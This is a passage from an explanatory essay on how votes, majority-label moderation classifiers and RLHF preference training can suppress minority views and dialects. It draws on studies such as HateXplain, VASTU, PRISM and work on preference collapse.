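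| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

The score therefore contains information about votes, though not very much in some forums. It was generally more accurate where voters had agreed more strongly. But the reference pool in this test included both the replies voters had preferred and those they had rejected, so the score measured how typical a reply was. Voters tended to prefer typical replies.

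This method is worse for a minority view than a vote, because it counts rarity itself against a reply. In an invented example, 140 of the 150 reference replies express one opinion, 10 express another, and readers upvoted all of them equally. If closeness is 0.8 between replies that agree and 0.1 between replies that don't, a new reply has an average closeness of about 0.75 on the majority side and 0.15 on the minority side. The method would prefer the majority reply although no reader objected to the other. Real embeddings often place opposing opinions on the same subject close together, which would narrow the gap.

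Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating-disorder support groups and for Russian-language groups that document conflict. In 54% to 58% of comparisons, AI judges, which the researchers had checked against human experts, preferred these models' replies to those of models simply trained on the same groups' posts. The judges assessed relevance (whether a reply suited the conversation) and authenticity (whether it sounded like a member). Neither criterion covers whether the reply might hurt someone, which matters a great deal in an eating-disorder group.

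Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". Silence doesn't necessarily mean approval, just as not flagging a video doesn't, and some members can't remove posts anyway. The method would also reproduce a group's harmful norms, and organised voting could manipulate it. They therefore advise against using it across a whole platform.

### Predicting what a community values

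*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise the comments a community values most. Its benchmark contains 75,000 comments from 2016 and early 2017, drawn from 15 subreddits on gaming, science, advice, politics and general questions. Half scored in the top 5% of their subreddit, and the other half scored below the 70th percentile. The researchers left out the comments in between, which made the task easier, and also excluded comments that moderators or the commenters themselves had removed.

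They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best system, a small language model called ModernBERT trained separately for each subreddit, averaged 0.74. Two other small models reached 0.70 and 0.71 when they were also given the comment being replied to. The best general-purpose chatbot model scored 0.62 from instructions alone. With simple instructions, these chatbot models missed more than 80% of the valued comments, often because they marked down jokes, swearing or short replies that members had enjoyed.

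The chatbot models in the test were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, so their scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Goyal and colleagues also ranked comments by how non-toxic a standard toxicity detector rated them. This ranking scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and that result doesn't depend on the age of the chatbots. Politeness and popularity differ, so a system trained on one won't reliably produce the other.

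Communities also rewarded different qualities. Supportive, polite language made a high score more likely in advice forums and less likely in gaming forums. Writing about oneself helped a comment in advice forums but hurt it in science forums. Yet one ModernBERT model trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, almost as high as the models trained on single communities. The pooled model had about 60,000 training comments, while the separate models had at most 4,000 each, so local data was much more informative per comment.

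The low-scoring half of the benchmark is harder to interpret because it must include many comments that members disliked and many that hardly anyone read. A model trained on these labels learns to treat ignored comments the same way as unwelcome ones.

### Why a vote total is a poor sample of opinion

A Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes, so it hides disagreement. A comment with 400 upvotes and 390 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. A dataset that keeps only the score can't distinguish the first comment, which may express a view that half the community holds strongly, from the second, which may be a mild joke near the bottom of the page.

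A comment's score, like its number of reports, also depends on how many people saw it. More people read comments posted while a thread is busy, and sites that sort by score then show the highest-scoring comments to even more people. The rule about later replies in the Stanford data removes the advantage of posting first, but a later reply can still score higher because it appeared at a busier moment.

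Votes also influence later votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik et al. ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, randomly assigning 101,281 comments to start with an artificial upvote, a downvote or neither. The artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. If two equally good replies would each have reached 20 points, an early upvote would raise one of them to 25, and a preference dataset would record that reply as better.

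Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and in the long run the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, adds in the summary *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the artificial votes drew more people into voting, but apparently not different kinds of people. At least part of the effect came from people changing how they voted.

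A single early downvote doesn't usually do lasting harm to a comment's score. But this result is an average over all sorts of comments, and correction requires readers who think the downvote was unfair. There may be few of them when a comment offends most of the community. One random downvote is also a much milder test than mass downvoting. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes could reflect a generally positive mood on that particular site. Early upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

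Over longer periods, the group of people voting changes. People whose comments keep losing points may post less, or leave and stop voting. In an invented example, a forum has 1,000 members, 200 of whom hold a minority view. If 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority leave each year and nobody joins, the minority falls from 20% to about 11% of members in three years. The votes would then look like a growing consensus, even though nobody had changed their mind. It is uncertain how much downvotes, rather than boredom or a new job, drive people away. But as Gerard and Volkova note, departed members and silent readers contribute nothing to a model of acceptance, although the model may still affect them.

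Vinitsky and colleagues had a related problem in their games. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, scores rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that punishment had eliminated some behaviour, so the log contained no new examples of it and the classifiers lost the ability to classify it. The researchers solved this by freezing the classifiers after an early stage. A forum that froze its norms would not lose them, but it would also preserve the judgements of whoever was voting at the time.

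### Where a community's own norms stop

Communities are arguably entitled to their own norms. A history forum may insist on careful evidence, a gaming forum may reward jokes that outsiders don't understand, and a support group may discourage debate. People who dislike these rules can usually talk somewhere else. A model that learns one community's preferences and serves only that community can be more useful to its members than a model that applies the same standard of quality everywhere. It may also protect minorities, since a small religious or political group can keep customs that a platform-wide vote would reject.

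The reply is strongest when members know the norms, have some say in them and can leave without losing much. It does not justify harm to members or outsiders, and it fails when a company applies the learned norm to people who never joined the community. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms "may be inappropriate when applied to another". A forum for salespeople, for example, might have judged their salesman differently.

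According to the counts in Gerard and Volkova, two cooking forums supply about a quarter of the original Stanford preference pairs, and r/changemyview, a debating forum, supplies about 11%. A reward model trained on the pooled pairs can pass these voters' tastes on, almost unnoticed, to every user of a chatbot. This is probably harmless in a question about bread. In a political argument, the pair doesn't show whether the higher-scoring reply was clearer or just reached a conclusion more voters liked.

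The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* suggests giving each community its own continually updated model, with weaker feedback from all of humanity to keep any model from endorsing atrocities. It also suggests rewarding models for pointing out that a claim is controversial and presenting the opposing case, instead of rewarding particular opinions. A vegetarian or an atheist could then reason from their own premises without having to defend them each time. This second proposal suits minority views better than the first, because feedback from all of humanity is another majority vote, which could weaken the norms of a harmless sect as well as restrain a violent one.

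## Moderation classifiers trained on majority labels

A company can pay raters to judge a sample of posts and train a classifier on their answers, instead of relying on whichever users report or vote. Organised campaigns can't easily distort these labels, because the company chooses both the posts and the raters. But companies usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, and classifiers trained on the results flag harmless posts that are written in minority dialects or merely mention a minority. They also miss abuse that most raters don't recognise.

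### From several raters to one score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many platforms are replacing classifiers of this type with language models.

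To train a moderation classifier on majority labels, developers typically ask three to ten raters to judge each post and keep the majority answer. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (*Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, 2023) note that developers usually delete the minority answers before publishing a dataset, so nobody can study them later. The trained model gives each new post a score, and the platform removes or reviews posts that score above a threshold, such as 0.7.

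OpenAI gave the raters for its moderation classifier more guidance. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the company wrote detailed categories and held regular sessions about cases where raters and its auditors disagreed. It also retrained raters in categories where their labels differed too much from the auditors'. This makes labels depend more on the written rule and less on each rater's taste, but it also removes some dissent before raters vote.

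The choice of posts to label also matters. Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about two. The company therefore also sent raters prompts that its current model flagged or classified with low confidence. This turned up far more violations, but mainly of kinds the model could already partly detect. Raters will see a coded threat that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence only if it turns up in the random sample.

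### How dissent disappears

Majority voting is good at removing random mistakes but works badly when a few raters know something the others don't. Suppose that 20% of potential raters would recognise a coded threat. The chance that most of a randomly chosen panel recognises it is about 10% with three raters, 6% with five and 1% with eleven. Adding raters therefore measures majority opinion more accurately but makes the label less likely to reflect the threat.

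Weerasooriya and colleagues give the example of a tweet telling someone "You're supposed to have a foreign name or something". Most raters thought the author didn't intend to offend, while a minority thought the offence was deliberate. Abusers often choose wording they can later defend as innocent, so the minority may well have been right, but a classifier trained on the majority label would learn nothing from their ratings.

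A developer can keep every judgement and still lose the dissent in training. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a post hateful. A model that must give one answer will match 70 of them by predicting "acceptable" and only 30 by predicting "hateful", so training favours the first answer. Most classifiers give a probability *q* instead, and training minimises a penalty called cross-entropy. For this post the average penalty is:

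loss = −[0.3 log *q* + 0.7 log(1 − *q*)]

This is lowest at *q* = 0.3, so the score still reflects the size of the minority, but a threshold of 0.5 turns it into "acceptable", as a vote would have. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch the post, along with every other post that 30% of raters call hateful, because the score doesn't show who objected or whether they recognised a threat or merely disliked an opinion.

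### The HateXplain study

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looks for these effects in HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three paid raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal.

The raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set they disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), they split between "hateful" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues concentrate on the boundary between those two labels. The other 57.4% may matter more to a platform deciding what to remove, because at least one of the three raters labelled each of those posts "normal".

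Raters disagreed most often on posts whose majority label was "offensive" (67.9%, against 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal). The researchers attribute this to raters' different thresholds for hate. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scale, since "offensive" is the middle category and raters can depart from it in either direction.

The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2019. The first learnt from majority labels and the second from soft labels, which keep the proportions of the vote, so that two votes for hate speech and one for offensive become 0.67 and 0.33. The third was a per-annotator model, with a shared base and a separate output for each of the 106 raters who labelled at least 50 training posts.

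| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on the hateful/offensive line | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

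All three models did much worse on disputed posts, and the overall accuracy of about 69% doesn't show this gap. Some of the gap comes from the test itself, because accuracy appears to mean agreement with the majority label. By that measure, a rater picked at random from three would score 100% on posts where all three agreed, but only 67% on posts where two outvoted one. A classifier that scored 100% on the disputed posts would still disagree with the outvoted rater on every one of them.

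The confidence figures are stronger evidence of a problem. When the first model erred in distinguishing hateful from offensive posts, at most one of the three raters had chosen its answer, yet its average confidence was 71%. A platform that sent only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss many of these mistakes. The per-annotator model was less accurate on such posts but also much less confident, so a platform could more easily identify its doubtful cases for review.

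### Why keeping the votes did not close the gap

Soft labels record the share of raters who chose each label, so the majority's answer still has the largest share. If two of three raters chose "hate speech", a model that had learnt the proportions 0.67 and 0.33 perfectly would still give "hate speech" as its single label, so it would be about as accurate as a model trained on majority labels. Three votes are also a crude measure of opinion. If the public were evenly split between two labels, three raters would agree unanimously a quarter of the time, and the soft label would then show complete agreement.

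The per-annotator model had a different weakness. To judge a new post, Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 106 raters, which amounts to another vote. If 80 predictions lean one way and 26 the other, the average will usually favour the 80. They acknowledge this and suggest that jury learning, which lets a developer choose how much weight each group gets, would be a better test. HateXplain has no demographic data about its raters, so they could not run that test or tell whether the outvoted raters had anything in common. They also tested only one dataset and one old model, so larger models might behave differently.

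Individual votes can still be useful when a developer wants to know how divided raters would be. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) tested how well models could spot arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, each labelled by five raters. Fine-tuned models scored about 0.67 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, whether they learnt from majority labels or vote shares. A model trained to predict how many of the five raters would say yes was just as accurate, and it was better at predicting how much the raters would disagree. A platform could use such a model to treat a likely 3–2 split differently from a likely 5–0 vote.

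In their error analysis, the models remained undecided on 36% of the tweets that at least four raters agreed had no unstated part. These were disproportionately tweets that gave explicit reasons for a judgement. If a platform demoted posts with borderline scores, it would penalise people, including those with unpopular opinions, for explaining themselves. The models were detecting unstated premises rather than harm, though, so hate-speech classifiers may not make the same mistake.

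### Were the outvoted raters careless?

A developer might reply that majority voting mostly removes mistakes made by tired or inattentive raters. HateXplain can be used to test this because its raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For posts on the line between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues measured how much pairs of raters' highlights overlapped, dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had.

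Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 in the words they highlighted, and 58.2% had at least 0.5. Some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, which was not a statistically significant difference. If inattention had caused the disagreements, the raters who disagreed would probably have highlighted different words more often.

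This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of these disagreements but doesn't rule it out. A slur stands out, so even a rater who was skimming might highlight it. The test also doesn't cover disputes in which one rater thought the post was normal. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that any single 2–1 split could result from a misreading.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied hate speech on TikTok. One rater marked 37% of comments as anti-immigrant, while the other five marked between 16% and 29%. The strict rater's rate was 40 percentage points higher than the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but close to theirs on clear-cut comments. The difference was probably not due to carelessness, since a careless rater would more likely have been erratic on every topic.

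### Harmless speech that classifiers flag

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises early research on bias against dialects, which dates back to at least 2019. That year, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from the labels. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If such raters form the majority on a panel, their ratings become the labels that count as correct.

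The problem persists in classifiers that anyone can download. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular one, toxic-bert, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high in the "identity hate" category. These scores don't lead to removals until a platform sets a threshold, and Ghimire argues that this apparently neutral choice causes most of the harm.

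Mentioning a group can also raise the score. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 69,000 artificial examples that paired insults with groups of people and with objects such as a black blanket. This also improved detection of real hate, so developers can fix some biases, if they notice them, without changing how raters vote.

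In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. In one test, they swapped only the identity words in a sentence, so the result didn't depend on raters' opinions of the sentence. All five services gave higher hate scores when the words referred to LGBTQ people instead of the corresponding majority. The services showed little or no such bias against Latino and Asian people. In another test, Google's service marked 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

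The services also flagged between 41% and 77% of the HateXplain posts labeled acceptable. These error rates are harder to interpret because HateXplain's labels are disputed, and some of the flagged posts were probably ones that one of the three raters had found abusive. Because the audit treats the majority label as correct, it can't show whether the majority was wrong.

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of solidarity within the group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective and eight systems built on language models, four of them designed for moderation. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the affected community. They measured each system's agreement with the community majority using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected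 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 over all three slurs, and nearly all scored below zero for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the systems did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

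The F1 of another model, ShieldGemma, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with a sentence allowing reclaimed language added to its policy. But the gain came from lower scores for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so the model became more lenient without getting better at telling them apart.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a moderation system usually lacks this information. The models were also old by late 2026 (the general-purpose ones included GPT-4o and Llama 3), and newer ones may do better. Still, a platform that used any of these systems would have removed many posts that members of the community considered harmless.

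These studies are about dialects, identities and slurs. They give much less direct evidence about rare opinions expressed in ordinary language, which a classifier may treat differently.

### Abuse that classifiers miss

The same audits found that classifiers missed many attacks, especially those without slurs. On ToxiGen, a partly artificial dataset of veiled prejudice, Hartmann and colleagues found that the five commercial services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful statements. Perspective missed the most and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the abuse but also caused more false alarms, so the raters' labels were not the only cause of the misses.

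Sabadin and colleagues point out that a platform that raises its removal threshold to spare speakers of a dialect also removes fewer attacks on them. They tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful messages from similar harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, though the team tested no commercial services.

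Some abuse goes unnoticed because of who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 17,280 Americans rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They disagreed about 85% of the comments, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen many contentious ones. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ participants as for other participants.

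Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used this survey to simulate moderation teams. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew 20 participants, let one of them decide whether to remove each comment, and calculated how much perceived toxicity fell for each group. They matched the teams in turn to the American population, survey respondents who had moderated, respondents who had not, and Reddit's moderators. Depending on the kind of team, perceived toxicity fell by 9% to 11% for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and by 14% to 18% for everyone else. Black participants had the smallest reduction of any racial group, at 11% to 14%.

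Majority voting appears to make it harder for a small group to get equal protection. When one person judged each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual people were as well protected as others once they made up about 40% of the team. When five people voted, that share rose to about 70%. Black participants needed about 60% to match white participants. Chen and Lee had to estimate many of the individual votes for this test, because the average comment had only about five real ratings.

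Being outnumbered can't be the whole explanation, because a team that matched the population reduced perceived toxicity by 27% for Hispanic participants, who are also a minority. The simulation measures what each group finds toxic, which includes comments its members merely dislike, and many of the comments were not attacks on the group. Still, the simulation shows that a representative panel won't necessarily protect every group equally.

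### Do language models copy the majority?

A language model can apply a written policy without any majority labels for the task, so it might avoid these errors. But researchers still tend to check such models against majority labels, and there is some evidence that the models reproduce majority judgements better than individual ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders and found that most models agreed more with the coders' majority than with the individual coders.

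This doesn't prove that the models are unusually conformist. Suppose three people and a model each independently give the most common answer 80% of the time. The model will agree with any one person 68% of the time and with the majority of the three 74%. Anyone whose judgement is typical will agree more with a majority than with an individual, because the vote cancels out some of the individual's deviations.

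*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of language models used as judges, notes that the models tend to agree with one another more than people do, even on subjects as contested as hate speech. A platform that replaced five human raters with five language models might therefore see near-unanimous verdicts on posts that divide the public. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, majority votes among language models matched human majorities well for clearly defined categories but less well for satire.

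In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what share of raters would give each answer. The tasks included hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of comparisons, but on the posts that divided raters most, they estimated the split better in only 57%.

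Models trained to reason through problems with a single correct answer did worse than their ordinary counterparts on these divisive posts, winning only 18% of comparisons. When Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs, they found the reasoning models usually wrote as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The ordinary models more often discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

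Language models can estimate disagreement reasonably well when asked to. On the most divisive hate-speech posts, the best model misjudged the share of raters who chose a given label by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 25 for a small classifier trained on human votes. Asking a model directly for the share also gave better estimates than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. A moderation system doesn't get this estimate if it prompts the model only for whether a post breaks the rules.

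## Chatbots trained on raters and user feedback

Moderation classifiers affect which posts stay up. Chatbot companies also use human judgements to shape what their models write, and this training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers. Studies of raters and reward models show that it matters who the raters are and how developers combine their ratings, but they provide less evidence about what happens to rare opinions. Another problem with feedback from ordinary users is that they sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

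### From paired answers to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then train it on good answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how RLHF usually continues from there:

1. The developer collects two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
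3. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward.
4. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from.

Raters compare answers because this is much easier than writing an ideal one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answer was Jacob Zuma and the other was Cyril Ramaphosa. The person preferred the second, which was correct.

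To turn choices into rewards, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, the gap r_A − r_B that best fits their choices is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When 70% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

Only the gap between the two answers' rewards matters, so the rewards don't show whether both answers were good or both were terrible. The formula also treats disagreement among raters as random. The gap is 0.85 whether every rater would pick A seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. Some raters are inconsistent, but a developer who sees only the pooled choices can't tell their slips from the settled view of a minority.

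### How 70% becomes near-unanimity

In the last step, the developer looks for the chatbot that maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. The penalty also stops the chatbot from drifting towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect.

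This problem has an exact solution. For any two answers, it gives:

tuned odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and 70% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the tuned model favours A by 7 to 3, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, so the model favours A by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The table shows how often the tuned model would choose A over B for other splits.

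| Raters who prefer A | A's share with β = 1 | A's share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9999% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Developers use values of β as low as 0.1. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) used that value for the experiments in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of a popular training dataset. Their experiments used a common training method that doesn't need a separate reward model.

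A 70–30 split isn't unusual either. Two randomly chosen raters would disagree 42% of the time on a question with that split. In two well-known projects that Xiao and colleagues cite, people judging the same answers disagreed 23% and 37% of the time on average.

Xiao and colleagues worry more about the starting odds than about β. Even with β = 1 and a perfect reward model, the tuned model inherits any imbalance in the model it started from. If that model wrote B 99 times as often as A, and 70% of raters preferred A, the tuned model would still write B about 42 times as often as A. Preference collapse can therefore suppress a majority view as well as a minority one.

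To see how often the starting odds are this lopsided, the researchers drew pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The language models usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may explain part of this. An answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a long answer is generally far less likely than a short one. Many of these imbalances may therefore be between two wordings of the same answer, and this test can't show how often an opinion disappeared.

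The arithmetic above also assumes ideal training that runs to completion. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the chatbot closer to the model they started with, and real reward models may overestimate or underestimate the gap between answers. Xiao and colleagues note that adjusting β can partly correct for inaccurate rewards.

On many questions, a developer wants this near-unanimity. If 30% of raters preferred the answer that named Jacob Zuma, a good chatbot should still never give it. But a factual mistake and a legitimate minority view can have the same reward gap. On a contested question, raters may well prefer an answer that explains both sides, and the same process would then make balanced answers nearly universal. Whether a minority view survives would then depend on how fairly those answers describe it.

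Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the ideal chatbot would give A and B in the same 7 to 3 proportion as the raters. Their first version sometimes produced gibberish, and one answer kept repeating the word "thank". A revised version relaxed the rule for answers that the starting model was very unlikely to give, and it produced normal text. It reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

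Matching the raters' proportions is a questionable goal, though. Someone who asks a medical question once doesn't benefit from a 30% chance of hearing the less popular answer, unless that answer is also good. Other researchers have proposed training objectives that count each group's satisfaction separately.

### When several answers are acceptable

People who have to choose between two answers can't say that both are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but the wider federation of Malaysia dates from 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

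Researchers had 20 Malaysians judge AI models' answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged whether each answer was acceptable. They could accept all of the answers or none. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded the other answers that most participants accepted. Answers in position C, for instance, were the most popular on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

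Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The observed 79% therefore mainly reflects participants' leniency and can't show that they shared a hidden consensus about particular answers. Also, 44 prompts had no single winner, so the low count for position C may partly reflect how the researchers broke ties.

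The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they judged thoughtfully. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted another that weighed moral principle against career obligations, explaining that it gave realistic options.

Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so the effect on a chatbot is uncertain. A reward model scores every answer, and a runner-up can score nearly as high as the winner. But when β, the penalty for departing from the original model, is low, even a small gap in score makes the runner-up rare. A choice between two answers also does not record that everyone found the runner-up acceptable. The discarded answers had majority support by definition, so the study offers no direct evidence about views that only a few people hold.

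### Whose ratings the model learns from

Most public datasets of this kind contain little information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They opened some conversations with a subject of their choice, some with one that mattered to their values, and some with one that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

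The sample included groups designed to represent the British and American populations, but overall it was disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English. Participants also chose their own topics, so a group that rates the models lower may have stricter standards or may have asked harder questions.

Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of various qualities in a chatbot from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people agreed about them. Reflecting the user's values averaged only 54, and ratings varied widely. Many people, including those whose opinions are rare, may therefore not want a chatbot that shares their opinions.

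Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided the problem of self-chosen topics by drawing all the answers from a single pool. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety training had given to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When several people rated the same answer, their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

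Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The "18% less toxic" in the abstract refers to this difference in odds, not a difference in the ratings themselves. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by political views or ethnicity, but conservatives and Black participants rated emotional awareness higher than liberals and White participants did. With only 138 Black participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how they rated toxicity.

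The researchers then trained seven small language models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' (by 0.049), and models trained on White participants' ratings showed more than models trained on Black participants' (by 0.046). Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, so the differences did not come from the amount of data.

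These differences are small, and their direction is hard to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50, but it has its own standard of what counts as emotionally aware. A group's model may have scored lower because the group's standard differed from GPT-4o-mini's, which would not mean the group's ratings were worse.

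### Does keeping disagreement help minorities?

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each reduced the models' toxicity on the same scale.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The most common rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer, chosen at random | 0.146 |
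| Only answers that all raters rated the same | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. The researchers conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and weakens training. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't preserve who disagreed or why.

A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly on a five-point scale with about three raters. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, all three raters would give different answers 48% of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" was often one rater's opinion, which would explain why majority voting did little better than choosing a rater at random. Averaging uses all three ratings, so it has less random error. Training only on unanimous ratings probably did worst because it threw away most of the data.

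The result is still a good reason to stop discarding ratings. It gives little information about minority views, because the researchers measured how much toxicity fell but did not test whether the models could still express unpopular opinions. A chatbot that avoided every controversial subject would have scored well on this measure.

### Dialects and mentions of minorities

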